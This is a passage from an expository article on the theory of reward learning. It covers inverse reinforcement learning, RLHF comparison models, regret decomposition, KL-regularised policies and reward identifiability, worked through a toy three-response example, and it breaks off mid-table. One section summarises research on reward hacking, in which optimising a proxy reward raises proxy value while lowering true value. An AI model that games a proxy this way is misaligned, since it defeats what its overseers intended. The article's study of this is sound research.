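# Optimal with unlimited data, limited with finite data: what reward and policy learners can achieve

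## What does a reward learner estimate, and how is its policy judged?

Reward learning methods use machine learning to estimate what people want from their behaviour or judgements. The estimate is a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. A separate computation looks for a policy, or way of acting, that scores well on this estimate. The user judges the policy by what they actually wanted, which may differ from the estimate.

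The approach suits tasks whose goal is easier to recognise than to write down. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published use of learning from demonstrations, in which Google Maps estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips with a model of 360 million parameters. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16–24%. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives smaller cases, such as a health economist who infers from treatment decisions how physicians weigh risk against benefit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare a language model's responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training moves the language model towards responses with high predicted reward. Lee, Kim and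 colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, also list essay scoring and speech-quality assessment as uses.

An estimate made from finite data is nearly always a little wrong. Even with unlimited data, it can stay wrong if its assumptions are false or if the data cannot determine the quantity being estimated. The theory of reward learning concerns how much each of these problems worsens the policy.

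### States, policies, value and regret

Theorists usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given s and a. A reward r(s, a) belongs to the step, and a discount γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards: with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. A policy π specifies the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted total

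V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where the average runs over starting states, dynamics and the policy's own randomness. Some authors fix a number of steps and drop the discount. The related quantity Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

People ultimately judge policies by the true reward r*, which the learner never observes. "Value" means value under r* unless the text names another reward. Many analyses assume a linear form, r*(s, a) = ⟨θ*, φ(s, a)⟩, where φ is a known list of d features and θ* is an unknown list of weights. For a language model, φ usually comes from the pre-trained network with its last layer removed (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*).

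The regret of a policy π̂ is the value it gives up against the best available policy π*:

Regret(π̂) = V(π*) − V(π̂).

In online learning, regret usually means the total payoff lost while the data are still being collected (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). The regret defined above excludes that loss and depends only on the final policy.

In a simple example, a language model can give three responses to a prompt: A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 0 and −1. There is only one step, so the dynamics and discount have no effect. Zhu and colleagues also treat language-model training as a one-step problem, called a contextual bandit, with prompts as states and responses as actions. The best policy always gives A and has value 1. Always giving B has a regret of 1, and always giving C has a regret of 2. Choosing uniformly at random has value 0, so its regret is also 1. In linear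 form, each response has its own indicator feature, and θ* = (1, 0, −1).

A reward can induce a policy in more than one way. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest value under the reward. A regularised policy maximises value plus a bonus for entropy (randomness), or value minus a penalty for departing from a reference policy. β is the weight on the bonus or penalty.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

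No dataset contains r* itself. A learner therefore needs a behavioural model, an assumed link from what people want to what they visibly do.

Demonstrations are records of the states a person met and the actions they took. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from them. If the model held that people always act optimally, one slip in the record would have probability zero and no reward could explain it. The usual model makes worse actions rarer without ruling them out:

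π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/β),

with the sum over all actions a′. This is the Boltzmann or softmax rule. As β falls towards zero the person always takes the best action; as β grows the choice approaches a coin toss. (Some papers write β or η for the inverse, 1/β.) In the three-response example with β = 1, a demonstrator gives A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define two versions of the rule. A Boltzmann-rational person weighs actions by the ordinary Q above, while a person who follows maximum causal entropy uses a "soft" Q, which counts randomness in future actions as a benefit. The two versions are the same in a one-step problem.

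Kang derives the softmax formula in two ways. In the economists' derivation, each action carries a private payoff that the observer cannot see, drawn from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, and the person takes the action with the highest sum of Q and this payoff. The probability of choosing a given action is then exactly the softmax with β = 1. In the machine-learning derivation, the person picks a set of probabilities to maximise expected Q plus entropy, which gives the same expression. Kang proves that no one can distinguish the two from a log of states and actions. But only the economists' derivation implies that a demonstrator who gives B was making the better choice on that occasion, for reasons nobody recorded. Rawat and Rust remark that, to an economist, it is unclear why a person should care about the entropy of their own policy.

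Comparisons are the other main source of data. A rater sees two responses, or two whole courses of action, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

The odds are thus the exponential of the reward difference. This is the softmax rule with two options, so the private-payoff derivation applies here too. In the example, raters prefer A to B 73.1% of the time, B to C also 73.1% of the time, and A to C 88.1% of the time. These probabilities depend only on reward differences, so rewards of 11, 10 and 9 would produce the same choices as 1, 0 and −1. Lee and colleagues note that adding a term that depends only on the prompt also leaves the optimal KL-regularised policy unchanged. Zhu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring the entries of θ to sum to zero, which θ* = (1, 0, −1) already does.

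### Fitting a reward to data

The standard estimator is maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter under which the observed choices were most probable. Equivalently, it minimises the average negative log-probability

L̂(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log P_θ(choice i),

where the sum runs over the n data points. This is the empirical objective. The population objective L(θ) is the expected value of the same quantity over the process that generates the data, and only someone with unlimited data could compute it. A learner minimises L̂ in the hope of coming close to the minimum of L.

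In the example, suppose raters compare only A and B, and A wins k of n comparisons. The empirical objective is lowest when the estimated gap between their rewards is log(k/(n − k)). In the population, A wins 73.1% of the time, which gives the true gap, log(0.731/0.269) = 1. If A wins two of three comparisons, the estimate is 0.69, and if it wins one, the estimate is −0.69. No sample of three comparisons gives an estimate of 1.

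If one response wins all three comparisons, which happens in 41% of samples, no finite estimate exists because the likelihood keeps rising as the estimated reward gap grows. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) relates the existence of the estimate to which pairs the raters compared and how lopsided the winning probabilities are. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting θ to a bounded set.

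For demonstrations, a data point is usually a whole trajectory of states and actions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure a fitted model by its excess risk, the amount by which its population objective exceeds the lowest that its class allows. Under maximum likelihood, excess risk equals the KL divergence from the expert's distribution of trajectories to the learner's, minus the smallest such divergence within the class. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. They call a problem well-specified if the class can reproduce the expert's distribution exactly, and misspecified otherwise.

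The same criterion can be used without a reward. Behavioural cloning fits action probabilities directly to the demonstrations by supervised learning and uses them as the policy.

### Three questions that look like one

There are three separate claims to make about a reward learner: it has a good fit, it has found the reward, and it has the best policy. Each can be false while the other two are true.

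If the data come from the behavioural model at θ*, then θ* maximises the population likelihood, or equivalently minimises L. This is because L(θ) − L(θ*) is then the average KL divergence between the choice probabilities under θ* and those under θ, which is never negative. Other parameters may produce the same probabilities, so θ* may not be the only maximiser.

If the behavioural model is wrong, θ* may no longer maximise the population criterion. Suppose the raters are noisier than the learner assumes, so that their choices respond to only half the reward difference. The criterion is then highest at (0.5, 0, −0.5). *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same rescaling for an expert whose temperature differs from the one in the learner's model. Even with unlimited data, the learner does not recover θ*, but the ranking is unchanged, so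 the greedy policy still gives A and has zero regret.

Whether the policy induced by θ* maximises value does not depend on data. An exact greedy policy in an unchanged environment maximises value by definition. Otherwise, this requires conditions on the environment, the objective and the available policies. An entropy bonus alone can make the policy suboptimal. With β = 1 and perfect knowledge of θ*, the regularised policy in the example gives the three responses with the demonstrator's probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. Its true value is 0.575, a regret of 0.425. The bonus also makes the scale of the reward matter. Under the noisy raters' halved reward, the regularised policy has a true value of only 0.32.

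The regret of a policy fitted to n data points is how much less reward it earns than the policy that θ* induces. Suppose response A has a true reward 1 higher than response B, and the learner gives whichever response raters prefer more often. After three comparisons, it chooses B with probability 0.18, so its expected regret is 0.18. After 25 comparisons, its expected regret is 0.007. The learner chooses the better response as long as its estimate of the reward gap has the right sign, even if the size is inaccurate.

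A reward estimate that is accurate on average does not guarantee a good policy either. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/n). They measure the error in a norm that weights each direction in parameter space by how much information the comparisons give about it. The estimated reward of a response that raters seldom saw can therefore be far off even when the bound holds, and a greedy policy may choose that response. They construct a four-action problem and a way of sampling comparisons for which the greedy policy's expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

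### Four sources of regret

Statistical learning theory has a standard way to divide up a failure to fit. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, define three errors:

- approximation error, the gap between the lowest population risk within the model class and the lowest possible with any predictor;
- statistical error, the largest difference between population and empirical risk anywhere in the class;
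- optimisation error, the gap between the empirical risk that the training algorithm reaches and the lowest empirical risk in the class.

The excess risk over the best possible predictor is at most the approximation error, plus twice the statistical error, plus the optimisation error. The statistical error counts twice because the argument moves from population to empirical risk at the trained model, then back at the comparison model. Older accounts often assumed that training minimises the empirical risk exactly. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018) credits Bousquet and Bottou with observing in 2008 that a separate optimisation term lets the analysis cover approximate algorithms.

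That inequality concerns fit. Regret needs a fourth term, since two rewards can fit equally well and induce different policies. Take induced policies to be greedy, and compare four of them. Let π₁ be the best policy that any reward with the lowest population objective in the class induces. Let π₂ be the policy that this particular learner would reach with unlimited data, π₃ the one that an exact fit to the n data points induces, and π̂ the policy that training actually delivers. Then

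Regret(π̂) = [V(π*) − V(π₁)] + [V(π₁) − V(π₂)] + [V(π₂) − V(π₃)] + [V(π₃) − V(π̂)].

The bracketed terms are, in order, the losses from the limits of the model class, lack of identifiability, sampling and imperfect optimisation. Only the last two can be negative, because a lucky sample or early stopping sometimes improves a policy.

| Source of regret | A case in the three-response example | Effect of more data of the same kind |
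|---|---|---|
| Limits of the model class | The learner's only feature is length, and A and C are equally long | None: regret stays at 1 |
| Lack of identifiability | Raters never see C, and the learner happens to score it highest | None: regret stays at 2 |
| Sampling error | Raters compare A with B three times | Expected regret falls from 0.18 at n = 3 to 0.007 at n = 25 |
| Imperfect optimisation | Training stops while the policy still gives B a fifth of the time | None: the remedy for the regret of 0.2 is more computation |

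In the length case, A and C must receive the same reward because the learner cannot tell them apart. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, A's wins over B balance C's losses to B. The best fit then gives every response the same reward, so the learner picks at random.

So only sampling error shrinks simply because n grows. The other three need a different remedy, though the division is less clean in practice than in the table, because a larger dataset lets the learner use a larger model class, and new kinds of comparison can resolve what more comparisons of the old kind could not.

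*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) separates statistical misspecification, where the class is too small to represent its target, from behavioural misspecification, where the person does not choose in the way the model assumes. Enlarging the class, for example by using a bigger network, can correct the statistical kind but not the behavioural kind, and may fit the wrong model of the person more exactly.

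The sources of error can also multiply one another. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on policy error in which a sampling term is multiplied by two factors. The sampling term falls roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The first factor measures how strongly reward recovery and the states visited in the target task amplify the sampling error. The second, 1/c₀, grows when the demonstrations identify some directions in parameter space only weakly. More data still help when c₀ is small, but if the bound is tight, halving c₀ roughly quadruples the number of demonstrations needed for the same accuracy.

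### Why alignment researchers want guarantees

Imitation and supervised training tie a system fairly closely to what people already know how to do. A chess program trained on human games may play somewhat better than the players it learned from by combining their strengths, but to find strategies that no human has played, it needs something like a reward to maximise. If very capable systems optimise learned rewards in open-ended settings, whether they do what people intend will depend heavily on how reliable the learning method is, and researchers would like to know that before deployment.

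Tests alone may not show whether a model is safe. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting. A theorem can bound regret across a whole class of settings, under assumptions that anyone can inspect. For a given reward learner, the useful questions are whether it converges to a good enough reward, how much data that takes, and how much error a slightly wrong model of human behaviour causes. Theorems that answer these questions do not show that a trained network pursues the reward it was trained on.

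Much of the early theory assumed infinite data and a correct behavioural model. Skalse and colleagues make both assumptions and name them as the main gaps in their results, because real datasets can be quite small and human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

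## When does the true reward yield the best policy?

If a learner could compute the value of every policy exactly, optimising r* would give the best policy by definition. Real learners plan with a model of the environment, add a regularisation term, search a limited class of policies and stop after a finite amount of computation. The policy they obtain from the true reward is the best one if five assumptions hold:

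1. the learner optimises the same reward that people use to judge the policy;
2. the learner has the right dynamics and discount;
3. the objective it optimises has the same regularisation as the one used for judging;
4. the policy class contains the optimum;
5. the optimiser finds the optimum.

All of these except the first can fail even when the learner has the exact θ*, so more data about the reward would not help.

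### The reward, the dynamics and the discount

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) studied learners that optimise a proxy, meaning a reward that differs from the true one. They call a proxy unhackable if raising a policy's value under the proxy can never lower its true value. Almost no proxy is unhackable when the learner may use any randomised policy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem to say that two rewards that each distinguish between policies can be unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order. This holds for any set of policies that contains all the small variations on one of its members.

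In the three-response example, suppose the proxy overrates B, with rewards of 1, 0.5 and −1 for A, B and C. The greedy policy still gives A and has no regret. But switching from a policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time to one that always gives B raises the proxy value from 0.2 to 0.5 while lowering the true value from 0.2 to 0.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition of a good proxy too restrictive. The definition is stricter than necessary for a fully optimised greedy policy, which only needs the proxy's top choice to be right. But the rest of the ranking matters when the learner stops early or the best policy is unavailable.

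A wrong model of the dynamics can also lead to a bad policy, even if the reward is exact. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the standard bound, the simulation lemma, on how far a policy's value in the model can be from its value in the real environment. The bound grows in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), for reward errors and to the square of that horizon for dynamics errors, because a wrong prediction about the next state also affects the predictions for every later step. With γ = 0.9 the two factors are 10 and 100, and with γ = 0.99 they are 100 and 10,000. The bound is loose for large errors, since no policy's value can be off by more than the total reward available. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives a bound that grows less than proportionally with the dynamics error and cannot be improved, even by a constant factor.

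A wrong dynamics model is in one respect harder to make safe than a wrong reward. With a finite set of policies, there is nearly always a proxy reward that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves an impossibility result for dynamics models on large policy sets, similar to the one for rewards, but finds no matching guarantee for finite sets.

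Changing the discount alone can change the best action. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives a reward of 2 after five steps. With a true discount of 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 1.18, so waiting is better. A learner that plans with a discount of 0.8 values the delayed reward at 0.66, so it takes the immediate reward and has a regret of 0.18.

A learner that infers the reward from demonstrations also uses the dynamics and discount for that inference. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that nearly all the usual behavioural models are sensitive to errors in either. One source of this sensitivity is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. These additions cancel along a path, except for a term that depends on the starting state, so they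 do not affect which policy is optimal. With a different γ they no longer cancel. A learner with the wrong discount can therefore explain the demonstrations perfectly with a reward that leads to bad choices under the right discount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that even a slight error in the discount can cause a large error in the reward, if shaping does not change the behaviour the model predicts and actions have any influence on the next state. This is a worst-case result, and the error may be small for a particular task.

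### The best policy under a KL penalty

For the assumption about regularisation, it helps to know exactly what the regularised optimum is. Start with a single step, a reference policy π_ref that gives every action some probability, and the objective

J(π) = E_π[r(a)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. This follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1, which is an equality only at x = 1 and gives −KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log(q(a)/p(a)) ≤ Σ (q(a) − p(a)) = 0.

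Now define

π_β(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β log(π_β(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z. Substitute this into the objective, and the terms in π_ref cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_β).

The policy affects only the KL term, which is zero when π = π_β and positive otherwise. So the unique optimum is π_β, which has the Gibbs form. Its regularised value is β log Z, and any other policy falls short of that by exactly β KL(π ‖ π_β). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the same argument for language models. In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) shows that the argument needs no calculus, and notes that control theorists had the formula by 2007 and that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

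In the three-response example, with a uniform reference and β = 1, the soft policy has the highest regularised value. Its probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and its plain value is 0.575. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.266, so its regularised value is 0.31. Always giving A has the highest plain value, 1, but the KL penalty of log 3, or 1.10, reduces its regularised value to −0.10, which is 0.41 lower than the soft policy's.

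The formula also gives the regret from optimising a wrong reward. With the same penalty, the proxy that overrates B produces probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The regularised regret of this policy is the KL divergence from it to the right policy, which is 0.027. The proxy's greedy policy had no regret because a greedy policy depends only on which choice ranks highest, whereas a soft policy depends on every reward difference.

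For a task with several steps, apply the one-step result at the last step, use β log Z as the value of arriving in each state, and work backwards. This gives the equations in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026):

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)],

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β),

π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).

The expectation over the next state s′ is an ordinary average. Another derivation of soft policies treats planning as statistical inference and conditions on the agent having acted optimally. When the dynamics are random, this derivation replaces the average with β log E[exp(V(s′)/β)], which makes the agent seek risk. For example, if an action leads with equal probability to states worth 2 and 0, its future value should be 1, but with β = 1 the inference formula gives 1.43, as though the agent had some control over which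 state it reached.

### The cost of a soft policy

People often add an entropy bonus or KL penalty to make training easier, and then care only about plain reward. There is a simple limit on how much this can cost. Let π* maximise the plain value V, let π_β maximise V plus β times the entropy H summed over T steps, and let there be |A| actions. The entropy of one step is between 0 and log|A|, so

V(π*) ≤ V(π*) + βH(π*) ≤ V(π_β) + βH(π_β) ≤ V(π_β) + βT log|A|.

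The middle inequality holds because π_β is optimal for the regularised objective. The soft policy therefore loses at most βT log|A| of plain value. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the discounted version, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of T.

In the example, the limit is 1.10 and the loss is 0.425. The loss falls much faster than the limit as β shrinks. At β = 0.2, the loss is 0.007 and the limit is 0.22. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, prove that in general the loss shrinks exponentially in 1/β, at a rate that depends on the problem. They also give a nearly matching lower bound.

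With many actions, though, β may have to be very small before the exponential decline helps. Suppose one response in a million has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. At β = 0.1, the good response is 22,000 times as likely as any single bad one, but there are so many bad ones that the policy gives the good one only 2% of the time. The loss is 0.98, not far below the limit of 1.38. Halving β to 0.05 reduces the loss to 0.002.

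A good reference policy reduces the loss from a KL penalty. Müller and Cayci show, by the same kind of argument, that this loss is at most β times the divergence from an optimal policy to the reference, counted over the states that the optimal policy visits. In a one-step problem where the reference gives the best response one time in a thousand, the bound is 6.9β, however many other responses exist. If the reference never gives the best response, the bound is infinite and the penalised policy can never give it either.

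### When the optimum is out of reach

A policy class may lack the optimal policy because the network is too small or its input omits a relevant feature. Suppose two prompts are equally common. On the first, answer A has a reward of 1 and answer B has 0; on the second, A has 0 and B has 3. The best policy answers A to the first and B to the second, for an average reward of 2. A policy that cannot distinguish the prompts does best by always answering B, for an average reward of 1.5.

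Optimising the true reward over the restricted class still finds that policy. Imitating the unrestricted optimum does not, because the best fit to its answers gives A and B half the time each and earns 1. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for learning from comparisons. Suppose the reward class contains r* but the policy class lacks the optimum. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, fitting a reward and then optimising it gives the available policy with the highest regularised value. Direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, can give a policy with a lower regularised value.

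Even if the policy class contains the best policy, training may not find it. Policy gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters step by step in the direction that raises its value. Cen and colleagues note that value is not a concave function of these parameters, even with one state, and that training can get stuck on plateaus where the gradient is almost zero. In some problems, the ordinary policy gradient method takes time exponential in the number of states and the effective horizon.

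They analyse natural policy gradient, a variant of policy gradient that corrects for how the parameters affect the action probabilities. With an entropy bonus and exact evaluation of each policy, the number of iterations needed for an error of ε grows like log(1/ε). In the best earlier guarantee they list for a fixed step size without the bonus, that number grows like 1/ε. If the evaluations are slightly wrong, training converges at the same speed until the error levels off at an amount proportional to the evaluation error.

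The bonus thus helps the optimiser but breaks the assumption that the policy is trained and evaluated with the same regularisation. Cen and colleagues therefore choose β = (1 − γ)ε/(4 log|A|), so that the bonus accounts for only half of the permitted error. For three actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, β is about 0.002. With the largest step size they allow, such a small β does not slow convergence. A planner that still cannot reach the optimum may get more true reward by optimising a different reward.

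### Why the true parameter fits best

So far the reward has been known. A learner that has to estimate the reward relies on the fact that θ* fits unlimited data best, which can be proved in one line.

Let ℓ(θ) = −L(θ) be the population log-likelihood. In a well-specified model the observed choices have distribution P_θ* for some θ*. Then

ℓ(θ*) − ℓ(θ) = Σ P_θ*(x) log P_θ*(x) − Σ P_θ*(x) log P_θ(x) = KL(P_θ* ‖ P_θ) ≥ 0,

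where the sums run over possible choices x. So θ* is a maximiser, by the same inequality that proved the Gibbs form, applied to the data instead of the policy.

The probability of a demonstrated trajectory is a product of starting-state, transition and action probabilities, and the first two are the same for every θ if the dynamics are right. They cancel in the ratio, leaving the KL divergence between the expert's and the model's action probabilities. This divergence is averaged over only the states that the expert visits and summed over steps.

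The proof never mentions value. It would work equally well for a model of coin tosses. Suppose a demonstrator in the three-response example follows the softmax rule with β = 1, and consider two wrong estimates of θ* = (1, 0, −1):

| Estimate | Loss of log-likelihood per demonstration | Regret of the greedy policy | Regularised regret of the soft policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.1, −0.5) | 0.12 | 1 | 0.13 |
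| (5, 0, −1) | 0.94 | 0 | 0.36 |

The estimate (5, 0, −1) fits poorly because it greatly exaggerates the advantage of A, but the greedy policy still correctly chooses A. The estimate (1, 1.1, −0.5) fits much better, but it ranks B slightly above A, so the greedy policy chooses the wrong response.

Fitting the expert and maximising value lead to the same policy if the expert acts optimally for θ* under the regularised objective, and the learner uses a soft policy with the same β and is judged by the same objective. The expert's policy is then the Gibbs optimum. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the multi-step version of the earlier formula, in which the regularised regret of any policy is β times the KL divergence from its trajectories to the expert's. A policy that reproduces the expert exactly therefore has no regularised regret, and under this objective the better fit in the table has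 the lower regret.

The two quantities still differ when they are not zero, because they use the KL divergence in opposite directions. Likelihood averages over the expert's actions, while regularised regret averages over the learner's. An action the expert almost never takes has little effect on the likelihood unless the model rules it out, but it can affect regret more if the learner takes it often.

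Without the assumption about the expert, a perfect fit shows only that the learner behaves like the demonstrator. If the demonstrator gives B out of habit, so will a perfect imitator. An expert who is only softly optimal sometimes chooses worse actions, and a perfect imitator will choose them just as often. A learner that recovers θ* can avoid this by choosing greedily, and so do better than the expert.

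### Estimating a reward from sequential decisions

*Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2024) uses the likelihood argument to recover rewards from sequences of decisions. Economists use "structural estimation" to mean fitting the preferences behind behaviour rather than only the behaviour itself. The paper's model has β = 1, an entropy bonus and known dynamics, or at least a simulator.

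They first rewrite the likelihood in terms of value. In the soft-optimal policy for θ, log π_θ(a | s) = Q_θ(s, a) − V_θ(s), and Q_θ(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of V_θ at the next state. When these terms are summed along the expert's trajectories, each later V_θ appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is

ℓ(θ) = E_expert[Σ γᵗ r_θ(s_t, a_t)] − E[V_θ(s₀)].

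This is the reward that θ assigns to the expert, minus the best regularised value that any policy could get under θ. Adding the expert's entropy, which does not depend on θ, gives the negative of the expert's regularised regret. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the reward that minimises this regret, which is also the aim of min-max inverse reinforcement learning. This formula uses the expert's value under the estimated reward, whereas the learner's regret depends on the learner's own value under the true reward.

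Older methods solve the whole planning problem again each time they change θ, which is very slow when there are many states. Zeng and colleagues alternate between one step of policy improvement and one step on the reward. The reward step raises the reward of what the expert does and lowers the reward of what the current policy does, so θ stops changing once the two match on every feature. The policy adapts faster than the reward, so it stays close to the optimum for the current θ.

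The provable guarantees depend on the reward class. For a general non-linear reward, such as a neural network, the algorithm approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the empirical objective is zero. The squared gradient falls as 1/√K over K iterations, down to a floor set by errors in estimating Q. A stationary point may not be the best fit, so this result does not establish that the learner finds θ* or a good policy.

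For a linear reward the empirical objective is concave, and a stationary point is a global maximum. Zeng and colleagues also assume that the expert is soft-optimal for θ* and that the learner already knows the true reward of one reference action in every state, which makes the best parameter unique. If rewards lie between 0 and C, they state that

n ≥ 2C² log(2/δ) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

expert trajectories are enough for ℓ(θ*) − ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With C = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 74,000 trajectories. Without the known reference action, θ̂ may not converge to θ*, but the policy still converges to the expert's.

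The proof's weak point is its bound on the gap between the empirical and population likelihoods, which has the form of Hoeffding's inequality and so applies to a parameter fixed in advance. The estimate θ̂ depends on the data, so the proof needs a bound that holds for every θ at once. Such a bound usually requires somewhat more data as the number of parameters grows.

The guarantee bounds the discounted KL divergence from the expert's action probabilities to the learner's, in states that the expert visits. It does not directly bound plain regret, or regret in an environment with different dynamics. Zeng and colleagues outline an extension for unknown dynamics, which estimates the dynamics from data and penalises actions whose consequences the estimated model predicts poorly.

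Their experiments use simulated robots and neural-network rewards, so the guarantee for linear rewards does not apply. With five expert trajectories per task, their method scored highest on four of five tasks. On a hopping robot it scored 3,290, close to the expert's 3,531, while behavioural cloning scored 103. They also learned a reward from one trajectory of a four-legged robot and used it to train a robot with different dynamics. The resulting policy scored 188, compared with 156 for the next-best method and 320 for training on the true reward.

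## What can unlimited data not reveal about a reward?

Zeng and colleagues had only one demonstration when they transferred a learned reward to a new robot, but such a reward can fail in a new environment even after unlimited demonstrations. Many rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour, and observing more of it does not distinguish them. A reward is partially identifiable if unlimited data would narrow it down to a set of candidates but not to a single one.

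### The feasible reward set

Ng and Russell pointed out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrations. They also characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The expert may be optimising any reward in this set, which later papers, such as *Reward Compatibility* (2025), call the feasible reward set.

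*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a formula for the set in tasks with a fixed number of steps. The discounted version is

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − G(s, a).

Here V can be any function of the state. G(s, a) is the loss from taking action a instead of the best action. It must be zero for the actions the expert takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. Every such choice of V and G gives a reward under which the expert is optimal.

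Many rewards remain possible even with unlimited data. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 40 numbers. If the expert always takes the same action in each state, V has 10 free numbers and G has 30, for a total of 40. The demonstrations therefore restrict the reward only because G cannot be negative.

A softmax expert reveals more, because the frequency of a worse action shows how much worse it is. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the feasible rewards are then

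r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

The expert's policy now determines the 30 numbers in G, but V is still arbitrary. The policy shows the total of the immediate reward and the value of what follows, but not how much of that total comes from each.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that adding demonstrations from less skilled people to those of an optimal expert can also shrink the feasible set of rewards considerably.

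### Potential shaping

The freedom to choose V corresponds to potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where Φ is called the potential. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel except for −Φ(s₀), so shaping changes the return of every policy that starts in s₀ by the same amount and leaves each policy's regret unchanged.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that shaping the reward or multiplying it by a positive constant preserves the optimal policy. Without assumptions about the environment, any other change can make the optimal policy worse.

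As an example, suppose an agent with a discount of 0.9 starts in state S. Going left earns 1 and leads to state L, while going right earns 0 and leads to state R. The agent then stays where it is and earns nothing more. Now shape the reward with a potential of 2 at R and 0 elsewhere:

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Going left from S | 1 | 1 |
| Going right from S | 0 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
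| Each later step in L | 0 | 0 |
| Each later step in R | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 |

Under the shaped reward, going right earns 1.8 immediately, but the later steps in R subtract 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1.8. Going right is therefore still worth 0 in total, and going left is still worth 1. Under either reward, an optimal person goes left, and a softmax person with β = 1 goes left 73.1% of the time. We therefore can't tell which reward is the true one from any number of demonstrations in this environment.

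### What each kind of data leaves open

An ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Skalse and colleagues use this test to compare kinds of data. They let the reward r(s, a, s′) depend on the next state, which adds a second ambiguity. If an action can lead to two states, one can raise the reward for reaching the first and lower it for reaching the second, as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. They call this S′-redistribution.

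The table gives the main results for a learner that will use the reward in the environment where the data came from. It leaves out rewards for transitions the agent can never make, since those rewards do not matter in that environment. A fragment is any stretch of a trajectory, including a single step.

| Unlimited data | What remains open | Enough for the greedy policy? | Enough for the soft policy? |
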